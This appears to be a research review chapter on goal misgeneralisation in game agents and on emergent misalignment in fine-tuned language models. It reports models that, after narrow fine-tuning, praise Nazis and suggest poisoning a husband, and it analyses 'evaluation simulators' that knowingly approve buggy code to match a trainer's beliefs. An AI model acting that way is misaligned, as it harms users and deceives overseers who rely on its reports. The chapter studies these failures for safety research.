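"Go right" may be too simple a description of what the CoinRun agent learned. Its network has an actor, which chooses moves, and a critic, which predicts future reward. The critic predicted the most reward near the end wall, and the coin had no discernible effect on this prediction. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent walked through it in all 114 episodes in which it reached the wall, moving away from where predicted reward was highest. The actor and critic had therefore learned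 different proxies from the same rewards.

In a maze game, the agent is a mouse looking for cheese. When the cheese was always in the top right corner during training, the mouse went to that corner in the test and ignored cheese elsewhere. Other agents were trained with the cheese placed at random within a region around the corner. They found cheese in other parts of the maze more often as this region grew, but they continued to use location as a proxy until the region was quite large.

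The keys-and-chests game shows that a useful step towards the goal can also become a proxy for it. The agent receives a reward for each chest it opens, and each chest uses up one key. Training levels had twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key was a good strategy, but test levels had twice as many keys as chests. In the test, the agent routinely collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of an episode trying to reach the key icons in a corner of the screen, which show the keys it is carrying. The researchers suggest that the agent may have learned this proxy because it could collect keys more often than it could open chests, and the two were correlated in training.

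Low reward in this game could also mean that the agent had become worse at navigating. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) checks for this by counting the keys agents carry. Its test levels have at most three reachable chests, so an agent carrying more than three keys is probably overvaluing keys. The number of keys carried followed the same trends as the agents' failures, which suggests that they were still skilled enough to pursue the proxy.

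Langosco and colleagues also propose a general test for whether an agent has the wrong goal or no goal. It compares two explanations of the agent's path. Either the agent was trying to reach some goal, with a prior probability for each possible goal, or it was a "device", meaning a fixed table of reactions to whatever is in front of it. The agent's behaviour is goal misgeneralisation if the reward is low but the goal explanation makes the path more probable on average than the device explanation does.

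They tried this on computer-generated paths in a 20 × 20 grid. For paths that led efficiently to the place where the goal used to be, the negative logarithm of the probability was 14.1 under the goal explanation and 30 under the device explanation. Such paths were thus about eight million times (e^15.9) as probable if the agent had a goal. For an agent that mostly wandered at random, the test gave a probability of about 7% that it had one. The researchers acknowledge that this calculation soon becomes impractical in larger environments, and that it is hard to choose a sensible prior over goals.

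### A bad guide and a needless question

Researchers modified most of these games to produce the failure, but Rohin Shah and colleagues describe one case found by accident. An agent in a three-dimensional world had to visit coloured spheres in an order that changed every episode. It gained reward for each correct visit and lost reward for each wrong one. During training, a partner that knew the order was sometimes present, and the agent learned to follow it and remember the route.

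In the test, the new partner visited the spheres in the worst possible order. The agent followed it and did far worse than an agent moving at random. It could have detected the problem, because its input included the rewards it had just received. But in training, "follow the partner" and "visit the spheres in the right order" had led to the same route whenever a partner was present.

The other example uses Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and involves no reinforcement learning. The prompt contained ten worked examples in which the model evaluated an expression such as x + y − 3 after asking the user for the values of the unknowns. Every example had exactly two unknowns. The model did well with one or three unknowns, but when asked to evaluate 6 + 2, it first asked, "What's 6?" The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is unknown" and "ask at least one question before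 answering". The prompt also told the model to give the value once it knew all the variables, which favoured the first rule, the intended one.

Shah's team use "goal" for any task that a model's behaviour can be viewed as performing well, whether or not the model represents that task internally, so a habit of asking questions can count as one. They also require that the model could do the intended task in the new setting after a little tuning, which excludes models that lack the skill.

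With real products it can be hard to rule out a faulty reward. InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless, once gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store. It might have learned the goal "give an informative answer" from training questions that were nearly all innocent. But OpenAI had told its raters to put helpfulness first during training, so they may have rewarded answers like this one. Shah's team therefore list it only as a possible example.

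### Colour, shape and the random seed

In the games so far, the ambiguity was between a position and an object. Langosco and colleagues also tested an ambiguity between two visual cues, colour and shape. They trained an agent to reach a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a red line and a yellow gem. It chose the gem in 89% of 102 trials, leaving out those in which the red line blocked the way. Whether this counts as misgeneralisation depends on whether the designers wanted lines or yellow things, and the training reward did not distinguish the two.

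In *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023) investigated the result with more than 1,000 agents. They noticed that the game shrank each image before passing it to the agent, which made the line disappear about half the time and the gem only about a fifth of the time. They therefore drew new objects in pure colours and used small mazes without dead ends. These changes also cut the computing time for one training run from about 40 hours to 40 minutes.

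They then trained 100 agents that differed only in their random seed, which set the starting weights and the training levels. A trained agent took about 4 steps to reach an object, while one moving at random took 96, so a loss of skill was easy to detect. Most agents strongly preferred the yellow gem to the red line, as in the original experiment. When the line was green instead, many agents preferred the line and others still preferred the gem, and most remained skilled. Testing with only a red line would have hidden most of these differences between agents.

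This happens because the agent receives an image as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A yellow line is bright in both the red and green grids, so an agent can find it equally well using either one. If the agent relies on the green grid, a red line hardly shows up and the agent goes to the gem. An agent that relies on the red grid has the same difficulty with a green line.

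To test this, the researchers trained 100 new agents on plain black backgrounds. Roughly half preferred red lines and half preferred green ones. How much an agent preferred green lines to red ones explained 56% of the variation in its preference for the yellow gem over a red line. Ramanauskas and Şimşek conclude that the apparent preference for colour over shape came mainly from an arbitrary choice of colour channel. Shape may still play some part, because an agent that relies on the green channel can see both a green line and a yellow gem there, so colour alone does not explain why it would choose the line.

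A few random seeds produced stranger agents. Of 512 agents trained to reach a white line, only one strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly skilled. The researchers searched many measurements for oddities, so they were likely to find some. But if one seed in 512 produces a particular fault, a team that trains 100 copies with different seeds has only about an 18% chance of seeing it, and developers of large models usually train only one copy.

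### Several goals at once

Each agent described so far seemed to follow one rule, even if the rule varied with the seed. *Goal Misgeneralization as Implicit Goal Conditioning* (Dorn, Alex and Krueger, 2023) found that agents in a simple environment generally pursued a mixture of possible goals, and that it was often impossible to explain which one they chose. It suggests that subtle features of the environment may determine the choice. Such an agent could pass a conflict test in one maze and fail it in another that looks almost the same.

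A mixture need not be random, though. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to find objects of a particular colour and shape. Twelve trained on one object, and the other 96 trained on one object and then a second. They tested each agent on all 276 pairs of 24 objects, in 100 mazes per pair, including colours and shapes absent from training.

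They asked whether a single score for each object could summarise an agent's choices. If s_A and s_B are the scores of objects A and B, the probability of choosing A is

1/(1 + e^(−(s_A − s_B))).

Under this formula, an agent that chooses A over B 73% of the time and B over C 73% of the time should choose A over C about 88% of the time. The formula cannot fit an agent with circular preferences. Brown and Young fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object an agent would choose more often in each of the rest. They were right for 89.7% of those remaining pairs, although nothing in the training reward required consistent choices between unfamiliar objects.

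Shape influenced these agents more than colour did, the reverse of the original yellow-gem result. A cross shape had the strongest influence and the colour black the weakest. It therefore seems unsafe to assume that game agents generally prefer one cue over the other.

The order of training also affected what the agents valued. Features of the first object kept some of their value after training on a second object that did not share them. If the two objects shared a feature, the agent came to value that feature more and learned less about the second object's new features, much as in gradient starvation. Swapping the two stages could therefore change the final preferences considerably, even with the same two objects. Brown and Young built a simple model with a few adjustable parameters that predicts these preferences from the training history. This is encouraging because designers would like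 to predict an agent's behaviour before it meets a new situation, but the model has been tested only in mazes.

### A proof that correct feedback may not be enough

The experiments show that a model trained with a correct reward can still learn the wrong goal. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) states conditions under which no one can rule this out.

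Let U be the training objective, V some other objective, and S the set of situations available for training. A *policy* is a rule for choosing actions, and it is optimal for an objective if no other policy achieves a higher expected score. The training environment has *goal-environment ambiguity* between U and V if, in every situation in S, exactly the same policies are optimal for both. V *diverges substantially* from U if, in some situation, every policy optimal for V scores very badly on U.

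The lemma makes two assumptions:

1. The training procedure may return any agent that is optimal for U throughout S.
2. The environment is ambiguous between U and some V that diverges substantially from it.

It follows that training may return an agent that is fully competent outside S but pursues V there.

The proof uses an agent that acts optimally for V in every situation. Because of the ambiguity, its policies are also optimal for U within S, so by the first assumption training may return it. Since V diverges substantially from U, this agent scores very badly on U in some situation, which must lie outside S.

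In CoinRun, U is reaching the coin and V is reaching the right-hand end. If the coin is always at that end, the same moves are optimal for both. One training situation with the coin elsewhere would be enough to distinguish these two objectives, though perhaps not to distinguish reaching the coin from some more complicated proxy.

The lemma relies most on its first assumption, where "may return" means that, for all the developers know, the training procedure could produce that agent. The assumption would be false if developers knew that they had an inductive bias that reliably excluded agents pursuing V. Like the modest version of the counting argument about schemers, the lemma shows that a bad outcome is possible without showing that it is likely.

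### Is inductive bias only a tie-breaker?

Some researchers who analysed networks trained on the cheese maze reject the lemma as a general account of training. On that account, reward eliminates every goal that yields less than the maximum, and inductive bias then determines which of the remaining goals the network learns.

Their main evidence comes from training with the cheese at random places in a 5 × 5 region at the top right. Going to the corner and staying there no longer earns the maximum reward, because the cheese is usually somewhere else. If inductive bias only decided between goals that earn equal training reward, the mouse should have learned to go to the cheese. But it did not reliably go to the cheese when it was outside that region, and it did not always go to the corner either. The researchers conclude that the network had learned several goals, which they call "shards", and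 that each influences behaviour more in some situations than in others. For example, the mouse is more likely to go to the cheese when it is close by. None of these goals has to maximise the training reward by itself.

One reply is that hardly anyone holds the strict tie-breaker view, in which inductive bias only decides between models that earn equal reward. On that view, training would always favour a network that memorised every training level over one that followed a general rule and made a few mistakes, and few people expect that.

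The objection is nevertheless right about how training works. In the two-cue model with rare exceptions, training favours the proxy for a long time even though the intended rule fits the data better. Reward and inductive bias both affect which goal a model learns, so a proxy can persist even when it yields less reward than the intended goal.

This makes the safety problem broader than the lemma, which applies only to agents that are optimal throughout training. The mouse trained on the 5 × 5 region was not optimal throughout. Designers who add a few exceptions can remove goal-environment ambiguity in the formal sense and still get an agent that partly pursues the proxy. But an agent with several competing goals may be less single-minded than the lemma's agent, which does everything possible to achieve V.

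### Telling the truth or predicting the trainer

Friedl and colleagues developed their lemma to study whether developers can train an AI system to report honestly what it believes about facts the developers cannot check. Paul Christiano and colleagues had posed this problem in 2021 under the name *eliciting latent knowledge*.

Suppose a model learns to judge whether pieces of computer code are correct, and a human engineer supplies the labels. Two rules fit labels that are all accurate:

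- Answer according to whether the code is correct.
- Answer according to whether the engineer would believe that the code is correct.

The rules lead to different behaviour when the code contains a bug too subtle for the engineer to find. A model that follows the first rule reports the bug, while one that follows the second, which Friedl and colleagues call an *evaluation simulator*, approves the code even if it has detected the bug.

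They use the lemma to prove that if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training procedure that is indifferent between equally capable agents may return the simulator. U rewards matching the truth and V rewards matching the evaluator's judgement, so the two agree throughout training and differ where the evaluator errs.

Mistakes in the training feedback do more harm if the model can learn to predict them. Suppose the engineer always overlooks one type of bug, which appears in 2% of the training code. The simulator earns full reward, while a model that reports every bug correctly loses reward on that 2%. A second theorem states that, given some technical conditions, every agent that is optimal under such feedback is a simulator. One condition is that the agent's answers affect nothing in the environment except its own reward. The problem in this case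 is a faulty reward rather than ambiguity. Correcting the labels removes the reward for dishonesty but leaves both rules possible. Random mistakes do less harm because a model cannot gain by imitating errors it cannot predict.

The theorems do not show which rule training would favour. Predicting the engineer's belief seems to require a model of the engineer as well as an understanding of the code, so a preference for simple rules might favour predicting the truth. But a language model has already learned a great deal from people's writing about what they believe, so modelling the engineer could add little complexity.

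Honesty also differs from truth. Friedl and colleagues call an answer honest if the agent considers it the most probable one, so an honest agent can be mistaken. They show that honest and true answers coincide for a sufficiently capable agent with enough information. Their framework assumes that the agent and the developers describe the world with the same variables and understand each question the same way. Even defining an honest answer would be harder for a system whose concepts did not match human ones.

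The impossibility result applies to training procedures that evaluate agents only by their behaviour. It does not rule out honest AI, because a procedure that could examine a model's internal computation might select the truthful model over the simulator. Ordinary training may return either model, so it could still produce an honest one.

### Disputes over the evidence

*Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) is cautious about how well researchers have demonstrated goal misgeneralisation in general-purpose AI. It reviews 19 studies of eight properties that could help an AI system escape human control. Three co-authors separately rated each study on whether it measured the right thing, whether it covered it fully, and whether its results were likely to apply outside the experiment.

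The reviewers rated only one study of goal misgeneralisation, an experiment by Betley and colleagues in which narrow fine-tuning made language models behave badly in many other contexts. They gave it "proceed with caution" on all three counts. They judged goal misgeneralisation "weakly plausible", a label that describes the quality of the evidence, not the probability of harm. With stricter scoring it would have been "speculative". They object that the observed behaviour might be random or inconsistent, and that the usual definition of goal misgeneralisation mixes several kinds of failure.

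The review's coverage explains part of this verdict. Its search for studies ended in August 2025 and concentrated on influential work about general-purpose systems, so the ratings do not include the game experiments. The one study they include is an awkward test case because its models learned from harmful examples, whereas goal misgeneralisation in the strict sense requires correct feedback.

The game experiments are fairly good evidence, at least for small agents, that the agents had not simply broken down and begun to behave randomly. In the colour experiments, the agents mostly reached an object quickly whichever one they preferred, and Brown and Young could predict nearly nine in ten preferences between unfamiliar pairs.

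The complaint about definitions is harder to dismiss. Suppose an agent runs to the end of a level but has never learned to recognise a coin in the middle. By Langosco and colleagues' definition, this can be goal misgeneralisation, because the agent pursues a goal and earns little reward. Rohin Shah and colleagues would call it a failure of skill, unless a little tuning could teach the agent to collect the coin. Friedl and colleagues require the agent to be optimal for some other objective, but any behaviour is optimal for an objective that rewards exactly that behaviour. Their definition therefore needs to limit which objectives count as goals. Langosco's team do this with a prior over goals, and Shah's team do it by requiring the task to be non-trivial.

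An agent with a mixture of goals is hard to classify under any of these definitions. The failure is still real, because people can measure how often an agent skips the coin without agreeing on what its goal is. For safety, reporting which situations change an agent's choices may be more useful than naming its goal.

There is much less evidence about how often this happens in practice. Shah's team acknowledge that they designed many of their examples to produce the failure, so the examples are weak evidence of its frequency. They suggest changing features that never varied in training, one at a time, and counting how many changes lead to a misgeneralised goal. Researchers can also repeat such tests over hundreds of seeds for small game agents, but Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider this infeasible for the largest models.

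## Why narrow fine-tuning changes language models broadly

Fine-tuning a language model on one subject can change its behaviour on unrelated subjects. *Emergent misalignment* is broadly harmful behaviour that a language model shows after fine-tuning on harmful examples from one narrow domain. Jan Betley and colleagues discovered it by accident and published their results in February 2025.

Researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o, which then powered most versions of ChatGPT, on 6,000 requests for code and answers that each contained a security flaw neither the user nor the assistant mentioned. According to Quanta Magazine's *The AI Was Fed Sloppy Code. It Turned Into Something Evil* (2025), the model then praised the Nazis, suggested electrocution as a cure for boredom, and advised a user who was fed up with their husband to bake him muffins laced with antifreeze. Its answers were clearly misaligned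 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 5.9% of the time on a larger set. The original GPT-4o almost never gave such answers. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the researchers chose the eight questions because they elicited interesting behaviour, so the lower figure is a better guide to how often the model gives misaligned answers.

At least two rules fit the training examples equally well, "behave badly when answering coding requests" and "behave badly whatever the request". Every request in the data is about code, so more examples of the same kind cannot make one rule more likely relative to the other. Questions about boredom or husbands can test which rule the model follows, because the two rules call for different answers. The fine-tuned model follows neither consistently, since most of its answers to such questions are harmless,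 but it has clearly moved towards the broader rule.

Betley's team also trained two control models, described in *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026). They trained one on the same requests with secure answers, and the other on the same insecure answers but with users explicitly asking for vulnerable code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a security course. Neither model became broadly misaligned, so the flawed code alone can't explain the effect. Betley's team suggested that the stated purpose gives the assistant a non-malicious reason to write insecure code.

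Bayes' rule shows how fine-tuning on flawed code could make a model act maliciously. Suppose a well-meaning assistant puts an unrequested flaw in 1% of the code it writes, and a malicious one in 50%. Each flawed answer then multiplies the odds that the assistant is malicious by 50. If the user asks for flawed code, and both assistants would supply it 90% of the time, the same answer leaves the odds unchanged. But an assistant that is malicious only when writing code predicts the training data as well as one that is malicious everywhere. The calculation therefore explains why the model starts to act maliciously, but only the model's inductive bias can explain why it does so on other subjects.

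Harmless examples on other subjects count against the broad rule. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the insecure code with ordinary helpful conversations, the resulting GPT-4o models gave misaligned answers to the standard questions less than 0.4% of the time, even when 90% of the examples were insecure code. But when a system prompt told the models to write their answers inside a Python string, which resembles the coding data, the rate was 22.3% with 20% insecure code in the mixture and 25.0% with 90%. These models had learned to misbehave under a narrower condition, but when it held, they still did so in ways the training data never showed.

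The control with a stated purpose has a similar weakness. When questions came with a note about preparing materials for a class, GPT-4.1 models trained on that control gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time, compared with 0.3% for GPT-4o.

### Where the preference for the broad rule comes from

The most likely source of this bias is earlier training. A language model learns to predict text by many authors, and an author who is reckless about one subject is often reckless about others. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) suggests that a model therefore learns a compact representation of who is writing and uses it for every subject. Fine-tuning on harmful answers can then shift this representation, which may be easier than learning a new rule that applies only to code.

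A very small change to the weights is enough. *Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment* reports the effect in models with as few as 0.5 billion parameters, and after training only a single rank-1 adapter. Such an adapter changes a layer's output from Wx to

Wx + a(b·x),

where x is the input, W is the original weight matrix, and a and b are two learned lists of numbers. The direction of the change, a, is the same for every input, and only its size, b·x, varies. A narrow rule needs a b that gives a large product for the training subject and almost nothing for any other. For a broad rule, any b that gives a positive product for most inputs will do.

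*Follow the Gradient* (2026) summarises a related argument by Soligo and colleagues that the broad solution is more stable than a narrow one, has a lower loss and matters more for predicting pretraining text.

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, tried to steer training towards a different solution. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice, using a different schedule for the size of the training steps in each run. Some schedules reduced the step size smoothly, while others raised and lowered it in cycles, which might move the weights from one solution to another. They then looked for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better broad alignment than the other. The largest such difference in alignment was small, and it shrank as they sampled more answers, as a difference caused by noise would.

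None of the schedules produced a better-aligned solution at equal or lower loss. This fits the idea that the broad solution is easier to reach. But the search covered one model and one dataset, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that all the runs may have ended in the same solution, so a narrower one could still exist.

### Persona features

A *persona* is a consistent pattern of behaviour across tasks that one can describe briefly, such as "unsafe" or "sycophantic". In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI looked for personas inside GPT-4o. They trained a sparse autoencoder on part of the model's pretraining data, which gave 2.1 million directions, or features. They selected 1,000 features whose activity had risen in misaligned models, then added and subtracted each one to see how the answers changed.

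Ten features strongly controlled misalignment. Adding the most effective one, which the team calls the "toxic persona", made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models. The feature was active in every misaligned model they examined.

Wang and colleagues also trained reasoning models by reinforcement learning, rewarding wrong answers in a single domain. A reward is a number, so it contains far less information about how to misbehave than a written example. Broad misalignment still appeared, and references to a "bad boy" persona appeared in some models' written reasoning. The researchers infer that misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it.

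They had selected their features by examining models that were already misaligned. Nadaf instead extracted a persona subspace, a small set of directions, from Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful fine-tuning. The model processed the same response twice, once after a prompt describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once after a prompt describing the speaker as careful, so the difference between the two representations reflected the description. For each of four domains, Nadaf kept four directions in the model's 5,120-dimensional space. The overlap between domains averaged 0.513, compared with 0.00078 for random subspaces.

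Nadaf removed this subspace from the model's representations throughout a harmful fine-tuning run. This resembles activation patching, except that it removes components without replacing them. In a separate test, Nadaf added the subspace to the representations of the model that had no harmful training.

| Intervention | Broadly misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Harmful fine-tuning, nothing removed | 27.7% |
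| Harmful fine-tuning, persona subspace removed | 0.0% |
| Harmful fine-tuning, random subspace removed | 27.5% |
| No fine-tuning, persona subspace added at increasing strength | 0.0%, 0.3%, 5.6%, 19.8%, 45.4% |
| No fine-tuning, random vector added | None |

The results from adding the subspace are strong evidence that the model could already represent a broadly harmful persona. The results from removing it are harder to interpret, because the model also stopped giving bad advice in its training domain, where its score for the narrow behaviour fell from 0.902 to zero. Removing the subspace therefore prevented bad behaviour both in that domain and more generally, and may have removed the model's ability to represent a bad character at all. Nadaf also notes that the narrow and broad scores come from the same alignment rating, so anything that improves all answers will automatically lower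 the narrow score.

Removing the subspace after fine-tuning eliminated only about 36% of the misalignment. The trained model may have other ways to express the persona, or removal may be less effective at that stage.

The original control result also failed to reproduce in this model. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 1.8% to 5.2% of answers were misaligned, compared with 4.5% to 8.0% for the version with an educational purpose. Nadaf found that the first training step on insecure code pushed the model slightly harder towards misaligned answers than the first step on the educational version. But the difference was only about 7% of the push the two shared, and a step on harmless chat pushed harder than either. Nadaf's experiments therefore support the existence of a shared persona much better than they support the claim that the model infers bad intent from the code.

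### Stories about villains and answers from an assistant

Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, investigated what kind of text persona features come from. They used four open models with 7 to 27 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on subtly harmful medical, legal or security advice, 17% to 35% of the models' answers were misaligned, compared with less than 0.5% after fine-tuning on good advice on the same subjects.

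As in GPT-4o, single features controlled the effect. When added to Gemma 3 27B, a feature that responds to attempts to turn an assistant "evil" raised misalignment to 62%. Only a fifth of the features chosen for their meaning induced misalignment, but randomly chosen features almost never did.

The team then ranked a million web documents by how strongly they activated the effective features. The top documents contained recurring stories about villains, domination and harmful agency. The models' pretraining data are not public, so the team used these documents as a substitute.

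Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment. But when a language model turned the same content into questions and answers, fine-tuning on those pairs did, even across models. Harmful subject matter is therefore not enough to cause it, and Vetter and colleagues suggest that the structure of a response or the phrasing of machine-written text explains the difference.

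Two other results suggest that the structure matters. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned models on chemistry questions with answers written by people on a public forum. The most downvoted answers caused broad misalignment, so machine-written phrasing is not necessary. The most upvoted answers also caused some, which suggests that part of the damage came from fine-tuning itself. In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) changed the format of harmful datasets but kept their content, for instance by presenting bad medical advice as the output of a computer function. Training on the code format produced 52.5% less misalignment on average than training on the advice format.

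We would expect this if fine-tuning changes how the model represents the assistant's character. A decent author can write a story about a villain, so the story is weak evidence about its author's character. Harmful advice in the assistant's own voice is much stronger evidence. But advice also resembles the test questions more than a story or a computer function does, which could explain some of the difference.

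### A line for predicting broad behaviour

If fine-tuning strengthens a shared persona, the amount of bad behaviour in the training domain should predict the amount elsewhere. Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?* with five models from several families. They fine-tuned the models to give unsafe or sycophantic answers in one domain, varying the learning rate, amount of data and other settings. For each resulting model, they measured the share of answers that showed the persona in the training domain (p_in) and in another domain (p_out).

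The two rates approximately follow

Φ⁻¹(p_out) = α + βΦ⁻¹(p_in),

where Φ⁻¹ is the probit transform, also used in the work on accuracy on the line for image classifiers. The slope β and the intercept α depend on the pair of domains. With all five models together, R² was 0.97 for unsafe behaviour that spread from medical advice to do-it-yourself advice, and at least 0.9 for all 14 pairs in the main comparison.

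Predictions for a new model are less reliable. When the team fitted the line to four models and predicted the rates of the fifth, the median R² was 0.94 for sycophancy but 0.67 for unsafe behaviour. Slopes can differ quite a lot between models. For unsafe behaviour that spread from extreme sports to medicine, OLMo-3-7B had a slope of 0.16, while the other models had slopes from 0.39 to 0.66.

Most training settings moved a model along its line without changing the slope much. For the largest model, slopes differed by at most 0.13 between training all the weights and training small adapters of various sizes, and by no more than that between different penalties on large weights. Using these settings to reduce bad behaviour elsewhere will therefore also reduce what the model learns in the training domain. This agrees with Zhang and colleagues' failure to find a better-aligned solution at equal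 loss.

Restricting which layers could change had a larger effect. For unsafe behaviour that spread from medicine to do-it-yourself advice, the slope was 0.63 when only the first three layers could change and 0.37 when only the last three could. For unsafe behaviour overall, training the late layers gave a lower slope than training the early ones in all ten pairs of domains, and in 48 of 50 comparisons within individual models.

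A lower slope is not always an advantage. Suppose that both lines have an intercept of −1, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Unsafe answers in the training domain | Elsewhere, slope 0.63 | Elsewhere, slope 0.37 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.5% | 7.0% |
| 50% | 15.9% | 15.9% |
| 90% | 42% | 30% |

In this example, the lower slope reduces unsafe answers elsewhere only when more than half of the answers in the training domain are unsafe. Mukherjee and colleagues likewise report less transfer from late-layer training once a model has learned the behaviour well.

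These results show that narrower solutions exist, although ordinary fine-tuning does not find them. It is unclear why training only the late layers favours them. Perhaps changes to early layers affect the shared persona representation, while changes to the last layers come after the model has used it. But when the team added an "unsafe" direction at different depths instead of training the layers, the slope did not fall with depth. Training only the late layers also did not narrow sycophancy, which appeared about as often outside the training domain as inside it whichever layers the team trained.

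### Has the model forgotten its safety training?

An alternative to the persona-shift explanation is that fine-tuning partly undoes the training that made the model safe. *Replicating the Emergent Misalignment model suggests it is unfiltered, not unaligned* argues that the insecure-code model partly reverts to predicting the kind of text people write online. GPT-4o rated the fine-tuned model's answers as far more likely than its own to have been written by a person. Many of the fine-tuned model's answers were odd but harmless, such as a plan to make kindness mandatory. An author of the original paper replied that the test should have included the control models, which had also become less coherent. The post acknowledges that the model trained on secure code lost coherence without becoming misaligned.

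Schreiber and Goldstein also describe the effect as an erosion of alignment. They fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and found consistent emergent misalignment in only two, both with more than 200 billion parameters. On average, the models had learned 93% of the coding task before misalignment became detectable. Models that were better aligned at the start lost more alignment (r = −0.60), as the forgetting account predicts. But a model that starts with a higher score can also lose more, and Schreiber and Goldstein acknowledge that the correlation may reflect a general sensitivity to fine-tuning.

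The best way to test whether narrow fine-tuning causes misalignment by making a model forget its safety training is to fine-tune a model that never had any. Wang and colleagues used a version of GPT-4o that OpenAI had trained to answer every request and had not trained to refuse harmful ones. It showed no general misalignment at first, but fine-tuning on bad advice made it about as misaligned as it made the ordinary version. Losing learned refusals therefore cannot be the main cause of the misalignment, at least for supervised fine-tuning of this model.

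Narrow fine-tuning seems to do more than undo a model's safety training. In the original experiment, the model fine-tuned on insecure code still refused to give a recipe for napalm, Quanta Magazine reports. Betley's team found that it gave malicious answers to innocent questions much more often than models fine-tuned to stop refusing harmful requests. Zhang and colleagues compared fine-tuned models with the pretrained models they were built from. On two large sets of questions, the fine-tuned and pretrained models' harmlessness scores usually differed significantly, and the average correlation between them was only about 0.3. If fine-tuning had simply returned the models to their earlier state, the scores should have matched more closely.

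### Has it lost the ability to keep personas apart?

Costa and Vicente (2026), in *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, propose that harmful fine-tuning also damages a model's ability to represent different characters. If fine-tuning had changed only the assistant's default persona, the model should still play other characters well. They asked models from four families to play 100 characters and answer a questionnaire about moral values. They repeated each question ten times, and the models answered with ratings from 0 to 5.

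After GPT-4o was trained on insecure code, its characters gave more extreme ratings. They chose 0 or 5 in 73% of answers, compared with 19% before fine-tuning and 48% after training on secure code. Each character also answered less consistently when asked the same question repeatedly. The consistency score fell by 75% on average, but it also fell by 60% after training on secure code, so fine-tuning in general caused much of this inconsistency.

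None of the models showed a detectable loss on a broad test of knowledge. The fine-tuned GPT-4o also made no mistakes on a simple task with the same answer format, so a failure to follow instructions cannot explain the change. In one large Qwen model, the representations of 1,000 characters varied along fewer dimensions after insecure-code training.

These findings are hard to explain by a shift in the default persona alone, but collapse alone does not explain why the assistant's answers become malicious instead of merely crude or erratic. A shift towards one persona may help explain the malicious answers, since Nadaf showed that adding the persona subspace can produce harmful answers without any fine-tuning. Costa and Vicente treat the two processes as compatible, and both may occur in the same model.

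### Does training against its own beliefs cause it?

Misalignment can also follow from training data with no harmful content. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers to questions about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. They sorted the answers into five levels of wrongness. When the training answers were about mathematics, the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions rose from 4% at the mildest level to more than 60% at the highest. The fine-tuned models wrote wrong answers but still gave the right ones a higher probability in multiple-choice questions. The team suggests that this conflict between a model's written answers and the facts it has learned causes the misalignment.

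To test this, researchers taught the model 12 false versions of recent events, one at a time, using two kinds of training data. For the first kind, the model that wrote the data had instructions to assert the false event and never admit that it was false. For the second, its instructions described a coherent world in which the event had happened. The researchers removed the instructions before fine-tuning, so the trained model saw only the resulting conversations. The second kind of data produced less misalignment for 11 of the 12 events. With the first kind, misalignment was higher for events where the model still represented the true event more strongly (r = 0.96, excluding one outlier).

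This is a problem for attempts to predict misalignment from the apparent persona in the data. The two versions looked almost equally dishonest and manipulative when measured along directions for those traits, but they led to different amounts of misalignment. The results still fit a broader version of the persona account, in which the model learns to be an assistant that says things it believes are false.

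Conflict with beliefs cannot be the whole explanation, however. Li and colleagues also used a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a fondness for out-of-tune recorder solos, and it caused misalignment even though statements of taste make no false claims about the world. Misalignment also doesn't consistently increase with how wrong the training answers are. Wang and colleagues found slightly more misalignment after subtly wrong advice than after obviously wrong advice, although their scoring counted absurd answers as incoherent.

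### One evil persona or several?

Even if personas are involved, fine-tuning may not switch the model to the same evil character in every conversation. Li and colleagues used representations from before the harmful fine-tuning to predict which questions would receive harmful answers. For each of 822 questions, they measured the distance between its representation and the average representation of the training prompts. Questions closer to that average tended to receive more harmful answers after fine-tuning, and the rank correlation between distance and harmfulness averaged −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

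When they instead instructed models to act evil, this pattern mostly disappeared, with an average correlation of −0.08. Fine-tuning therefore had a different effect from telling a model to be evil everywhere. Fine-tuned models seem to fall somewhere between behaving badly only in the training context and behaving badly everywhere, and they behave worst on inputs similar to the training data. The results of Dubiński and colleagues with Python strings are consistent with this.

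Different datasets can also shift a model in different directions. In an OLMo model, the misalignment directions from medical and financial advice were very similar, with a cosine of 0.77, while those from medical advice and insecure code were almost unrelated (−0.04). In a model trained on bad medical advice, removing its own misalignment direction lowered misalignment from 4.5% to 1.3%, but removing the insecure-code direction raised it to 15.3%. Nadaf found close agreement between three misaligned models, but all three had learned from bad advice in a similar format, so the finding may not extend to other kinds of data. Misaligned models may still have some mechanisms in common. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) ranked attention heads, the components that move information between words, by their role in misalignment. Three of the top five positions recurred in every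 fine-tuned model it tested.

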